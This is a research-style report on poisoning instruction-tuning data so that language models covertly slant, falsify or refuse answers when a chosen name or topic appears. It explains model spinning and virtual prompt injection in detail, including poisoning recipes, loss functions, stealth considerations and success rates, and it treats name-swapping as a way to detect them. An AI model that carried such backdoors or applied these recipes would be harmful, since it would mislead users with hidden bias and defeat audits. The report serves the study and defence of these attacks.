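# Poisoning attacks tied to named entities and topics in instruction-tuned language models, and what swapping the name reveals

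## How poisoned training data can tie a model's behaviour to a name

A large language model is a program that learns to write text from examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training data can change what it later writes. An attacker can make the model answer normally on nearly everything but give hostile, flattering, false or useless answers when a certain politician, company or issue comes up. Researchers have built many such models to find out how little tampering this takes. They have worked out two designs in detail. In model spinning, a summary or translation remains valid but is slanted the way the attacker wants. In virtual prompt injection, the model acts on an instruction that no user typed. A tester can look for the tampering by asking the same questions about two different names and comparing the answers.

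### Where instruction-tuning data comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. It then continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) attributes this to the gap between predicting words and following requests. Developers narrow the gap with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on instructions paired with good responses until it handles instructions it has never seen.

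These datasets are tiny next to the pretraining text. Alpaca, a Stanford model whose data reappears in several poisoning experiments, learned from about 52,000 pairs. Even so, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that few developers have people write the data from scratch, as the software company Databricks did for its Dolly-15k dataset, because of the labour. Many have a stronger model write the responses, a method that *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of instruction tuning, describes as distillation. Others compile material from users or crowdworkers, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, report that developers commonly save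 money by outsourcing the annotation or downloading ready-made datasets from public sites such as Hugging Face.

Each of these arrangements lets a stranger's text into the training set, but it is less clear how easily an attacker could exploit that in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that this route has been studied less than tampering with the public web.

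### Data poisoning and the poisoning rate

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A poisoned example has the same form as any other, an instruction followed by a response, and no example needs to state the rule the attacker has in mind.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of roughly 800 poisoned models for testing detection methods. One of its attacks aimed to make a model negative about Elon Musk. The researchers paired prompts about Musk with negative responses and matching prompts about other subjects with neutral ones, then added ordinary Alpaca pairs to preserve general ability. A model that fits all of this data has to write negatively about Musk and normally about everything else. Without the neutral pairs, it might have become negative in general, which any user would notice. An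 attacker who can add only a few pairs to someone else's dataset still gets much of this contrast, because the developer's own data supplies the normal behaviour.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training examples that are poisoned:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{number of poisoned training examples}}{\text{number of all training examples}}$$

In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1%, or 520 poisoned pairs in Alpaca's 52,000. The attacker's share of the examples about one name can be much higher. The original Alpaca data contained only seven instructions that mentioned Joe Biden, so with 520 poisoned pairs about him added, about 99% of the instruction-tuning examples on that subject are the attacker's. The rate also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues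 (2026) added ten poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones, which is about 1% of the examples but, in a typical configuration, 1.8% of the tokens.

Studies differ on whether an attack's success depends more on the proportion of poisoned data or on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. The number also mattered more than the proportion in their fine-tuning experiments. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a different kind of attack, which plants a fondness for a person, country or religion. In that study, 2,000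 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Neither result comes from an attack triggered by a name, so for those attacks it seems safest to consider both the number and the proportion.

### Rare strings and ordinary names

The trigger is the feature of a prompt that switches on the planted behaviour. The payload is what the model then does, such as slanting its answer, giving a false label or refusing to help.

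Early attacks on language models used nonsense strings as triggers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that begins with the letters "cf". A poisoned classifier gives that review the attacker's chosen label but judges other reviews correctly. Hardly anyone types "cf" at the start of a review by accident, so the backdoor stays inactive until the attacker or an accomplice gets the string into a prompt.

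A name differs from an odd trigger string because ordinary users type it often and with no ill intent. Hughes and colleagues give an example from their Musk attack. When asked to explain wind power, the model gives a standard explanation. When asked what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla's manufacturing depends on them, its answer includes complaints about the owner's broken promises and erratic management. The question contains no odd string, nor even Musk's name. The subject matter is the trigger, so someone who is just curious about factories can set it off.

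So the attacker can do all the work in advance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) require this in *Spinning Language Models*, where a poisoned summariser must slant its summary of any article that mentions the chosen name, including articles the attacker neither wrote nor edited. Yan and colleagues compare this kind of attack with jailbreaking, in which a malicious user coaxes a model into breaking its rules. A trigger made of ordinary words also reaches well-meaning users, who are far more numerous.

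Researchers use several labels for this difference. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the term "semantic" backdoor. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, contrast semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning, with syntactic ones, which depend on particular tokens. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term "identity trigger" for cases where the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged.

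A natural trigger is also harder to find. A filter can flag "cf" because it disrupts the sentence around it, but a politician's name is normal in a question about politics. Hughes and colleagues consider their Musk attack the stealthiest in their collection, since neither a search for unusual tokens nor an audit by someone with no reason to suspect that particular name will reveal it.

### Three roles a name can play

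A name can appear in a poisoned exchange as the trigger, the target or a planted mention. Two imaginary airlines, Corvane and Tellus Air, can illustrate these roles.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model's training data so that it refuses requests that mention the airline Corvane. A traveller pastes in a letter that mentions Corvane and asks for a Spanish translation, and the model declines. If the letter names any other airline instead, the model translates it. Corvane is the trigger because its presence in the prompt causes the refusal, even though the reply expresses no opinion about Corvane.

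The target is the person, organisation or topic that the planted behaviour favours or harms. For example, a model poisoned to react to the name Tellus Air might invent safety problems at Corvane when a traveller asks it to compare the two. Here Tellus Air is the trigger and Corvane is the target, so the model would still answer a question about Corvane alone fairly.

A planted mention could occur when a user asks for a short story about a summer holiday and the model has the heroine fly out with Corvane, an airline the prompt didn't name. The task of writing a story would trigger the payload.

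Real experiments cover much of this range. In the attacks on Biden and Musk, one person is both trigger and target, as is usual for slanted answers. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests that included phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". Biden was the trigger in those models but not the target. Sun and colleagues' poisoned models worked a chosen year, animal, place or personal name into poems and stories without being asked to. Replacing a name in a prompt tests whether that name is a trigger, but it can't remove a name that was never in the prompt.

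### Who could plant the poison

The attacker with the least power is a data supplier, someone who annotates examples for pay or publishes a dataset and promotes it. Yan and colleagues assume such an attacker, who can insert a small amount of data but can't control the training algorithm or how the finished model runs. Sun and colleagues add that their attacker can't touch the original model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), see or change the developer's standing instructions to it, or choose the order of the training data. A supplier also has to keep the share of poisoned examples low, because a developer might look at the data.

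A distributor of tampered models has more freedom. This attacker takes an openly available model, trains it further and uploads the result for others to use. Before the upload, the distributor controls the data, the weights and the training procedure, and can poison any share of the data. Das and colleagues poisoned up to 100% of it. After the upload, the distributor loses that control, and whoever downloads the model may train it again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov include outsourced training services and third-party training code among the routes for an attack.

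The developer may also be the attacker, and a developer controls everything, including the instructions that accompany each user's question. It could write "be negative about this politician" in those instructions, but users sometimes coax a model into revealing them, and an investigator could read them in the logs. Yan and colleagues give these as reasons a developer might prefer to train the slant into the model's weights, which contain no such sentence to find.

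Fendley and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data, and use "model poisoning" for attacks that also alter the training procedure. The difference is important to someone protecting a dataset, but someone who can only query the finished model may see the same answers either way.

### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

Authors disagree about what to call these attacks. Souly and colleagues define a backdoor as malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, such as when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. A name can be such a condition. But many researchers associate backdoors with an artificial key that the attacker inserts, and they prefer "targeted poisoning" for attacks without one.

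Yan and colleagues write that virtual prompt injection is, strictly speaking, a targeted poisoning attack, because its trigger is part of the core meaning of the user's request rather than something added to it. They also loosely call it a backdoor, because the attacker still defines a set of situations in which the model misbehaves. Sun and colleagues describe their planted mentions as an attack with no trigger. In this report's vocabulary, the task is their trigger, and the disagreement is only about terminology.

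### Scoring slant and counting successes

Because there are thousands of answers to check for tone, researchers have a second model do it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a sentiment classifier, a model that only labels text as positive or negative. Later work mostly uses a general language model as the judge. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, then kept only the sign and reported the percentage of negative answers. Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate negativity from 0 to 10 and divided the score by ten.

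The attack success rate turns such scores into one figure. Slightly simplified from the form that Fendley and colleagues give, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(M(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are test prompts that contain the trigger, $M(x_i)$ is the poisoned model's answer to one of them, and $F$ scores that answer from 0 (the payload is absent) to 1 (fully present). If $F$ is a yes-or-no verdict, the result is the share of answers that show the payload. If $F$ is graded, the result is an average strength.

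Two models can have the same average negativity but very different shares of negative answers. Suppose one model is extremely negative in four answers out of ten, scoring 1 each time, and neutral in the rest, while another is mildly negative in all ten, scoring 0.4 each time. Both average 0.4, but the share of negative answers, which Yan and colleagues report, is 40% for the first model and 100% for the second. Figures from papers that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

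The judging criterion also depends on the attack. For a payload that makes the model negative on any topic, Hughes and colleagues asked only whether the response was strongly negative. The Musk attack needed a narrower test, because an answer can be harshly critical of traffic without criticising Musk. For that attack, the judge labels the sentiment towards Musk as negative, neutral or positive, or as not applicable if the answer doesn't discuss him. The success rate is the share of negative labels among the answers that discuss him.

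Some payloads can be measured without a judge. Sun and colleagues search each answer for the planted word. Draganov and colleagues ask the model fifty variants of "Name your favourite ..." and count how often it names the target.

The poison may not account for all of a poisoned model's success rate. Using ChatGPT as a judge, Yan and colleagues found that Alpaca's answers were already negative 6% of the time on OpenAI and 10% of the time on abortion before any poisoning. A rate of 100% is also often impossible, because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for an opinion. An attack with a high success rate on trigger prompts is selective only if the payload doesn't appear elsewhere. Sun and colleagues measure this with the spillover rate, which is the same count taken on tasks the attacker did not choose. The attacker wants a success rate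 near 100% and a spillover rate near zero.

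## Model spinning: biased outputs that are still valid answers

A summary can be accurate and still slanted, because it has to leave out most of the article. One BBC report on floods in central Europe gave a death toll of at least 13, described mass evacuations, and mentioned the rescue of four farmers. A summarisation model led with the evacuation of about 1,000 people from a Bavarian town. When researchers replaced one word of the article with a trigger, the same model wrote that firefighters had rescued four farmers. Few readers would object to that summary, because the rescue was in the report.

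In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained a model to sound positive whenever a trigger appeared. They called this model spinning, after the political sense of "spin". They extended the work later that year in *Spinning Language Models*.

### One output, two requirements

An ordinary backdoor sets two tasks against each other. With the trigger present, the model can't give both the correct output, which is its main task, and the one the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the term "meta-backdoor" for a design in which it can. They write the attacker's requirement as a predicate, a test with a yes-or-no result, on the model's output:

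$$t^*_{\text{meta}}:\mathcal{Y}\to\{0,1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, and a value of 1 means that the output meets the attacker's extra requirement, called the meta-task. When the trigger is present, a spun model's output has to satisfy the meta-task and still do the main task well. On all other inputs, the model should just do the main task.

The test for the film-review classifier with the trigger "cf" is easy because it only compares two labels. Testing whether a summary is positive requires a second model, such as a sentiment classifier.

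The two requirements can coexist only if the task has many acceptable outputs. Two competent journalists will summarise the same article differently, and most sentences have several good translations, so an attacker can steer a model towards the acceptable versions that carry the desired bias. When only one label is correct, as in part-of-speech tagging or classifying film reviews by sentiment, a biased output is an error. A poisoned classifier that calls a hostile review favourable is wrong. An instruction-tuned model handles both kinds of task. An attacker could have it slant an account of a politician's record while keeping the answer valid, but changing the politician's year of birth would make the answer false.

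### Training a slant without slanted examples

In 2021 it looked impractical to plant a slant in the obvious way, by training the model on slanted summaries. The attacker would need positive summaries of many different articles about one name, and for a new product or an unknown politician those articles might not exist. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that people would have to write the summaries by hand, because a program that could write them was what the attacker was trying to build.

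They instead had an existing sentiment model score the summariser's output during training, and adjusted the summariser to improve the score. The sentiment model stayed frozen, meaning its own weights didn't change. Connecting the two models was difficult because training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the score. That calculation breaks down once the summariser outputs particular words, since a word can't change by a tiny amount.

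The solution was to score the summariser's probabilities before it picks any words. Suppose it is about to write the word before "lion" and gives "young" a probability of 0.5, "dangerous" 0.3 and "magnificent" 0.2. The sentiment model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. One can average the three embeddings with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and feed in the result. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this blend a pseudo-word. It matches no word in the dictionary, but the sentiment model can still score it, and a slightly higher probability for "magnificent" now gives a slightly different score. In their notation,

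$$\phi(\theta(x))=\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x))\times W^{\phi}_{\text{emb}}\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the summariser, $\phi$ is the sentiment model, $\sigma$ turns the summariser's raw scores into probabilities and $W^{\phi}_{\text{emb}}$ is the sentiment model's table of embeddings. Because training shifts the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, the model can still choose words that fit the article. It doesn't have to insert a stock phrase.

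The model being trained and the sentiment model have to divide text into the same tokens, or the attacker needs a table to convert between their vocabularies. Short outputs also end with blank padding, which the main task ignores, so the model could have raised its sentiment score by filling the padding with cheerful words. The researchers therefore excluded the padding from the sentiment score.

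To create training articles that contained the trigger, the researchers first copied each article and replaced a random word with the trigger, leaving the human-written summary unchanged. The model then learned never to mention the trigger in a summary, which defeats the purpose of promoting a name. They got better results by choosing a name that appeared in both the article and its summary and replacing it with the trigger throughout. This raised the share of positive summaries on trigger articles from 60.5% to 65.3%. Neither method involved writing slanted summaries, so someone who checked the altered dataset might notice one name appearing unusually often but would find no planted bias. The slant came entirely from the training procedure, so the attacker had to control training.

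That procedure minimises the following loss:

$$\ell=\alpha L_t^{x,y}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}^{x^*,z}+\frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha L_t^{x^*,\tilde y}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}^{x,\bar z}\Big)$$

An ordinary article is $x$ and its human-written summary is $y$. The copies that contain the trigger are $x^*$ and $\tilde y$. The label the attacker wants from the sentiment model is $z$, here "positive", and $\bar z$ is its opposite. Each term is small when the model does the following:

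- $L_t^{x,y}$: it summarises ordinary articles well.
- $L_{\text{meta}}^{x^*,z}$: its summaries of articles with the trigger strike the sentiment model as positive. This term plants the slant.
- $L_t^{x^*,\tilde y}$: its summaries of articles with the trigger stay close to the human-written ones.
- $L_{\text{meta}}^{x,\bar z}$: its summaries of ordinary articles strike the sentiment model as negative. This term stops the slant from spreading to everything.

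The weight $\alpha$ balances the main task against the meta-task. For the summarisation models, an algorithm set $\alpha$ automatically. The constant $c$ reduces the influence of the last two terms.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied $c$ and measured sentiment and ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. With the last two terms removed, 99.5% of the summaries of trigger articles were positive, but their ROUGE-1 score was 1.8, so they no longer summarized the articles. With the last two terms at full strength, only 21.7% of the summaries of ordinary articles were positive, about half the normal share. The researchers chose $c=4$, which left ordinary articles almost unaffected.

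### Results on news, patents and translation

The main experiments used BART-base, a 140-million-parameter model, which is tiny by present standards. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained it on about 204,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. Each run was meant to take less than a day on one graphics card. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik". They compared the spun model's summaries of each test article with and without the trigger added to the article. They also gave the trigger to a clean model to check whether the word alone changed the tone.

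The clean model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. The spun model's were positive 65.3% of the time with the trigger and 40.3% without it. ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2 with the trigger and didn't fall without it.

Model spinning also worked with other meta-tasks. Two used a classifier that detects toxic language. Another two used an entailment classifier, which judges whether one text supports another, to train the summariser to write summaries that supported the single word "success" or "disaster".

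| Meta-task | Clean model | Spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Negative sentiment | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Toxic language | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Insults | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Supports "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Supports "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% |

The percentages are the shares of summaries that the classifier gave the attacker's label. BBC summaries are rarely abusive, so the clean model's 31.3% suggests that the toxicity classifier was labeling many harmless summaries as toxic.

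The effect varied a lot between datasets. With the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8% for chat dialogues and from 42.7% to 54.3% for CNN and Daily Mail articles. On Newsroom, a collection from 38 publishers, the increase was only 2.5 points and came with a larger loss of quality than on XSum.

The strangest result was for patents. The clean model's patent summaries were positive 83.6% of the time, while the spun model's were positive 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 44.3% without it. Most of that 47-point gap came from the spun model's more negative summaries of ordinary patents, presumably because of the loss term that rewards negative summaries when there is no trigger. Someone who compared only the spun model's own outputs might attribute the whole gap to a positive bias toward the trigger.

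The slant was strongest when the model had the most freedom in what it wrote. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also spun GPT-2, an early text generator that continues a given passage. The share of its outputs that were positive rose from 48.3% to 94.4%, while its ability to predict text fell modestly. Translation quality fell more. For German to English, the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, while BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 39.4 to 32.1. For Russian to English, the share rose from 34.5% to 48.1%, and BLEU fell from 29.7 to 25.2. The researchers attribute the damage partly to the short texts, where changing one word can alter the meaning, as when an escaped lion became a "disgraced" lion in one translation.

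The model spinning researchers expected newer and larger models to give better results, but their one test of this on BART was mixed. A version with 406 million parameters wrote better summaries, but they were less slanted, at 61.0% positive compared with 65.8% for the smaller model.

### Common, rare and invented names

An attacker might want to promote a well-known name or a product nobody has heard of yet. To test whether it matters how common the name is, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov randomly chose triggers from the capitalised words and word pairs in XSum, some from the 500 most frequent and some that occurred only 10 to 100 times. They added joke names that did not occur in XSum and trained a separate model for each trigger. The clean model's share of positive summaries was again 41.2%.

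| Kind of trigger | Positive summaries with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Common word | Twitter 69.5%, Mercedes 70.1%, Michael 69.7% |
| Common pair | Crystal Palace 51.6%, Prime Minister 51.9%, United Nations 50.9% |
| Rare word | Studebaker 50.2%, Minsky 52.5%, Mozilla 70.7% |
| Rare pair | Bale Group 68.7%, Westminster Bank 52.0%, David Attenborough 49.6% |
| Invented name | Mark De Man 68.0%, Marsha Mellow 69.1%, Sal Manilla 62.8% |

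The attack worked with every name, and about as well with invented names as with famous ones. This supports the claim that it doesn't need existing opinions about its subject. Apart from Sal Manilla, the results cluster near 50% or near 70%, and both clusters contain common and rare names, so frequency doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. ROUGE-1 fell by two or more points for the names near 70% and by less than one point for those near 50%. Training seems to have usually settled on one of two compromises between slant and quality, and the name may have had little to do with which one.

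All of the triggers were proper nouns. In the earlier paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov guessed that common nouns would be harder to use because they appear in so many contexts, but saw little reason for an attacker to want one.

### How valid the outputs were

The claim that spun outputs remain valid rests mostly on ROUGE and BLEU, which count shared words and don't check facts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge this and deliberately use a lenient standard, because propaganda needs to be plausible but not necessarily true, and people share articles they haven't read.

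Their examples show that a summary can do well on those scores despite bias or invented details. For an article about an election in the Scottish town of Livingston, the positively spun summary reported "a strong sense of optimism" and placed the town on the banks of the River Clyde, which the article doesn't mention. The summary still scored 37.3 on ROUGE-1, against 32.1 for the clean model's. For the article about the escaped lion, a model trained to insult called the animal lazy and also outscored the clean model. In the earlier paper, a summary without the trigger said that Michelin had bought a tyre-fitting business for an undisclosed sum, while the summary with the trigger gave the price as £1.5 billion.

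Other spun summaries were slanted more subtly, as the definition describes. The negative summary of the lion story added that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. The attack was real and the article mentioned it, but it had happened at another park.

The same classifier guided the training and scored the slant of the finished summaries, so the model may have learned the classifier's quirks as well as a positive tone. A different classifier, or human readers, might have given lower scores. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which may be why the spun GPT-2, continuing the Livingston article, wrote about "fantastic food" and used the word "fantastic" repeatedly.

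### Slant passed on to other models

An attacker may not be able to train the model that people use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore tested whether the slant could carry over to a model that a victim trains normally, starting from something the attacker has tampered with.

The first test is the only spinning experiment that an attacker could carry out just by supplying training data. The researchers inserted the trigger into the XSum articles, had a spun model summarise them, and kept only the summaries that were both positive and reasonably close to the human-written ones. They added these 79,960 summaries to the original training set. A clean model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger was present, 12.5 points more than normal. The poisoning rate works out at about 28%, far above the 1% that later became usual in attacks on instruction tuning.

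In the second test, the attacker supplied a pretrained model. The researchers spun BART while continuing its pretraining on a different collection of news, then trained it on clean XSum data as a victim would. The increase was 6.4 points, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6. In the third test, the victim further trained an already spun summariser on clean summaries, which left an increase of 3.6 points.

Poisoned data preserved about half of the 24.1 points that direct spinning had achieved, and the tampered models preserved much less. The order of training probably explains the difference. A model trained on poisoned data learns the slant in the last stage, whereas a tampered model is later trained on clean data, which weakens the slant.

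The earlier paper supports this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a spun model on clean data for 50,000 steps, and the share of its summaries that were positive fell to 45%, close to the normal 41%. When they first set a random tenth of its attention weights to zero, 5,000 steps were enough. Even prolonging the attack's own training weakened it. After 300,000 steps the summaries were better, but only 49% of those with the trigger were positive. The loss rewards both quality and slant, and with longer training quality seems to have outweighed slant.

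### Articles that resisted, and a slant with no fixed object

In the main XSum experiment, about a third of the summaries of articles containing the trigger still weren't positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two reasons. The effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker can't control when other people write the articles. Some articles are also so grim that no coherent summary could be positive. For these articles, a summary can't be both positive and valid, though summarisation usually leaves room for both. The model also sometimes produced a string of positive words unrelated to the article.

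A spun model therefore won't slant every answer about its trigger, and a tester who tries only a few prompts could easily choose ones that don't produce the slant. Articles that would get a positive summary anyway won't reveal a positive slant either.

The slant need not favour the name that triggers it, because the meta-task's predicate takes only the output as its argument. Any positive summary satisfies the predicate, whether or not it is positive about the name. In the lion story, the trigger was "Bolshevik", but the lion became "badass". If an article describes a prosecutor charging the politician whose name is the trigger, a glowing summary might praise the prosecutor. A tester who asks a judge only about sentiment towards the name could therefore miss the attack, and would do better to score the tone of the whole answer as well.

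Later work is often more exact about what the sentiment is directed at. In the attack on Elon Musk, Hughes and colleagues counted only negativity directed at Musk himself. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that devised virtual prompt injection) takes the same approach when planting a slant. Its sentiment score gives most weight to the words around the target's name, to concentrate the slant there. The attack alters a finished model's weights in memory rather than poisoning its training data, but it uses the same kind of pseudo-words, made from blended embeddings, now with instruction-tuned models.

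### What instruction-following models changed

Once general models could follow instructions, an attacker could generate slanted training examples automatically by asking such a model to answer questions about a politician negatively. The argument that nobody could do this no longer held. The attacker also no longer needed the sentiment model, the pseudo-words, the special loss or control of the training code.

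In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) biased four chat models against a well-known public figure, whom they don't name, by fine-tuning each model on only 200 question-and-answer pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 pairs that were negative about the public figure and 100 of mixed sentiment on unrelated topics. On a sentiment scale from 1 to 5, the answers of the most affected model, Mistral-7B, averaged about 2.0 for the public figure and 3.8 for other topics. For the least affected, a DeepSeek model, the averages were 2.4 and 3.4.

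These gaps are between different subjects within one model, so the fine-tuning may not account for all of them. When Min and colleagues audited models they hadn't tampered with, they found that a Llama 3 model was already consistently negative about the same person.

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Shmatikov and Bagdasaryan (now spelled Bagdasarian) co-wrote, kept the requirement that a slanted output must also be a proper answer and made it more explicit by splitting it into two conditions. The attack succeeds only if the output has the slant the attacker wants and is also an appropriate response to the user's question about an image. Separate models can judge each condition, which is a stricter check than counting shared words. The attack hides its instruction in the image's pixels and leaves the model unmodified, so no name acts as a trigger.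 The researchers describe it as the equivalent of spinning at the time of use.

Das and colleagues combined an answer with a slant more crudely, joining an ordinary response to a biased one in some of their poisoned examples. They also found negative bias easier to plant than positive bias, whereas in the XSum experiments positive spin produced the larger increase. Differences in starting sentiment may explain this. News summaries lean negative, which left more room to make them positive, while Yan and colleagues found that clean Alpaca was already positive about Joe Biden and OpenAI in more than 80% of its answers.

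*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar way to pass a slant from one model to another. The attacker poisons the instruction-tuning data of a teacher model, whose answers then train smaller student models. In the paper's main example, the students learn to advertise an invented company called Gibble. The teacher's role is much like that of the spun summariser that wrote poisoned summaries for another model.

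## Virtual prompt injection: obeying an instruction nobody typed

In 2023 Yan and colleagues developed a general method for poisoning a model so that it follows an instruction nobody has typed. The attacker writes an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively," and has another model write answers that follow it. The attacker then trains the target model on those answers, so that it acts on the instruction whenever Biden comes up. Yan and colleagues call the untyped instruction a virtual prompt and the attack virtual prompt injection.

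The attacker only has to describe the desired behavior in a sentence, whether that is inserting a particular line of code or adopting a hostile tone.

### The definition

The attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt. The trigger scenario, $\mathcal{X}_t$, is a set of instructions that have something in common. Nobody could list every possible question about Biden, so the attacker defines the set with a description such as "discussing Joe Biden". If $p$ is the virtual prompt and $x$ is what the user types, the poisoned model $M$ should behave as follows:

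$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t\\ \text{a response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining two texts. If a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model should answer as though the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively." If a user asks for a pasta recipe, the model should give an ordinary recipe.

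The definition of virtual prompt injection, unlike that of model spinning, doesn't require the slanted answer to be valid. The answer usually will be valid, because the virtual prompt is added to the user's question. But an attacker could choose a virtual prompt that ruins the answer, so researchers have to measure answer quality separately.

The trigger scenario is also vaguer than the formula suggests. A question about American inflation in 2022 may or may not count as discussing Joe Biden, and the model has to learn the boundary from examples. Yan and colleagues expected complicated trigger scenarios and virtual prompts to be harder to learn, but they didn't test this systematically.

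### How a model learns an instruction it never sees

To make the poisoned data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied instructions about the chosen topic. They then added the virtual prompt to each instruction and gave the result to a more capable "teacher" model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Finally, they deleted the virtual prompt and paired the teacher's response with the original instruction. In symbols, each poisoned pair is

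$$(t_i, r_i), \quad\text{where } r_i=M^*(t_i\oplus p)$$

Here $t_i$ is an instruction about the topic, $M^*$ is the teacher and $r_i$ is its response. The virtual prompt shaped $r_i$ but appears nowhere in the pair, so searching the dataset for it would find nothing. The same teacher generated the responses in the original Alpaca data, so the poisoned ones probably didn't stand out in style either.

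Training makes each response more probable given its instruction. When hundreds of answers to different questions about Biden are all negative, a general tendency to be negative about Biden makes them all more probable at once, although the model could in principle memorise them one by one. As in the attack on Musk, normal answers to other prompts keep the tendency from spreading beyond its target. A new journalist could similarly learn a newspaper's line on a politician from back issues, without ever seeing the editor's memo.

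Two comparisons support this explanation. When Yan and colleagues paired the same Biden instructions with ordinary answers, only 0.5% of the trained model's answers about Biden were negative. When they had the teacher answer randomly chosen Alpaca instructions with the virtual prompt added, as in an attack called AutoPoison, 10.5% were negative. With the full method, which pairs instructions about the topic with slanted answers, 44.5% were negative.

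### Results on Alpaca

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, a weak model by present standards. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of topic and sentiment, negative or positive, replacing 520 training pairs with poisoned ones each time. The virtual prompt called for a sentiment that was "subtly more" negative or positive, and only where appropriate. They tested each model on 200 new instructions about its topic, none worded too similarly to the training instructions.

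They also gave the virtual prompt as an explicit instruction to a clean Alpaca and to the teacher, to see how much it would change their answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sentiment the attacker wanted.

| Topic and slant | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, prompt typed | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher, prompt typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
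| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% | 98% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 93% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

The poisoned model was more slanted than a clean Alpaca that had actually received the instruction. Alpaca wasn't very good at following instructions about tone, but the poisoned version could imitate a teacher model that followed them well. Answers about Biden and OpenAI had little room to become more positive. Answers about comparable topics, such as other politicians, barely changed.

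Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively, and OpenAI the easiest. Much of this difference was probably already in the poisoned data. The teacher's own answers (last column of the table) were negative most often about OpenAI and least often about abortion, and the poisoned models came close to the teacher on all three topics. Yan and colleagues suggest a plausible but less simple explanation based on pretraining. People have argued about abortion in print for decades, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject, so the model had less to unlearn about it.

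The slanted answers were also lower in quality. GPT-4 rated answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 for clean Alpaca and 5.3 for the negatively poisoned model. For OpenAI the rating fell from 7.0 to 4.4, and for abortion from 7.4 to 6.4. The teacher's rating fell by about as much when it was openly given the Biden instruction, so the loss seems to come from the bias itself and not from damage done by the poisoning. Quality hardly changed on general instructions. Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers and found the bias hard to spot without looking things up.

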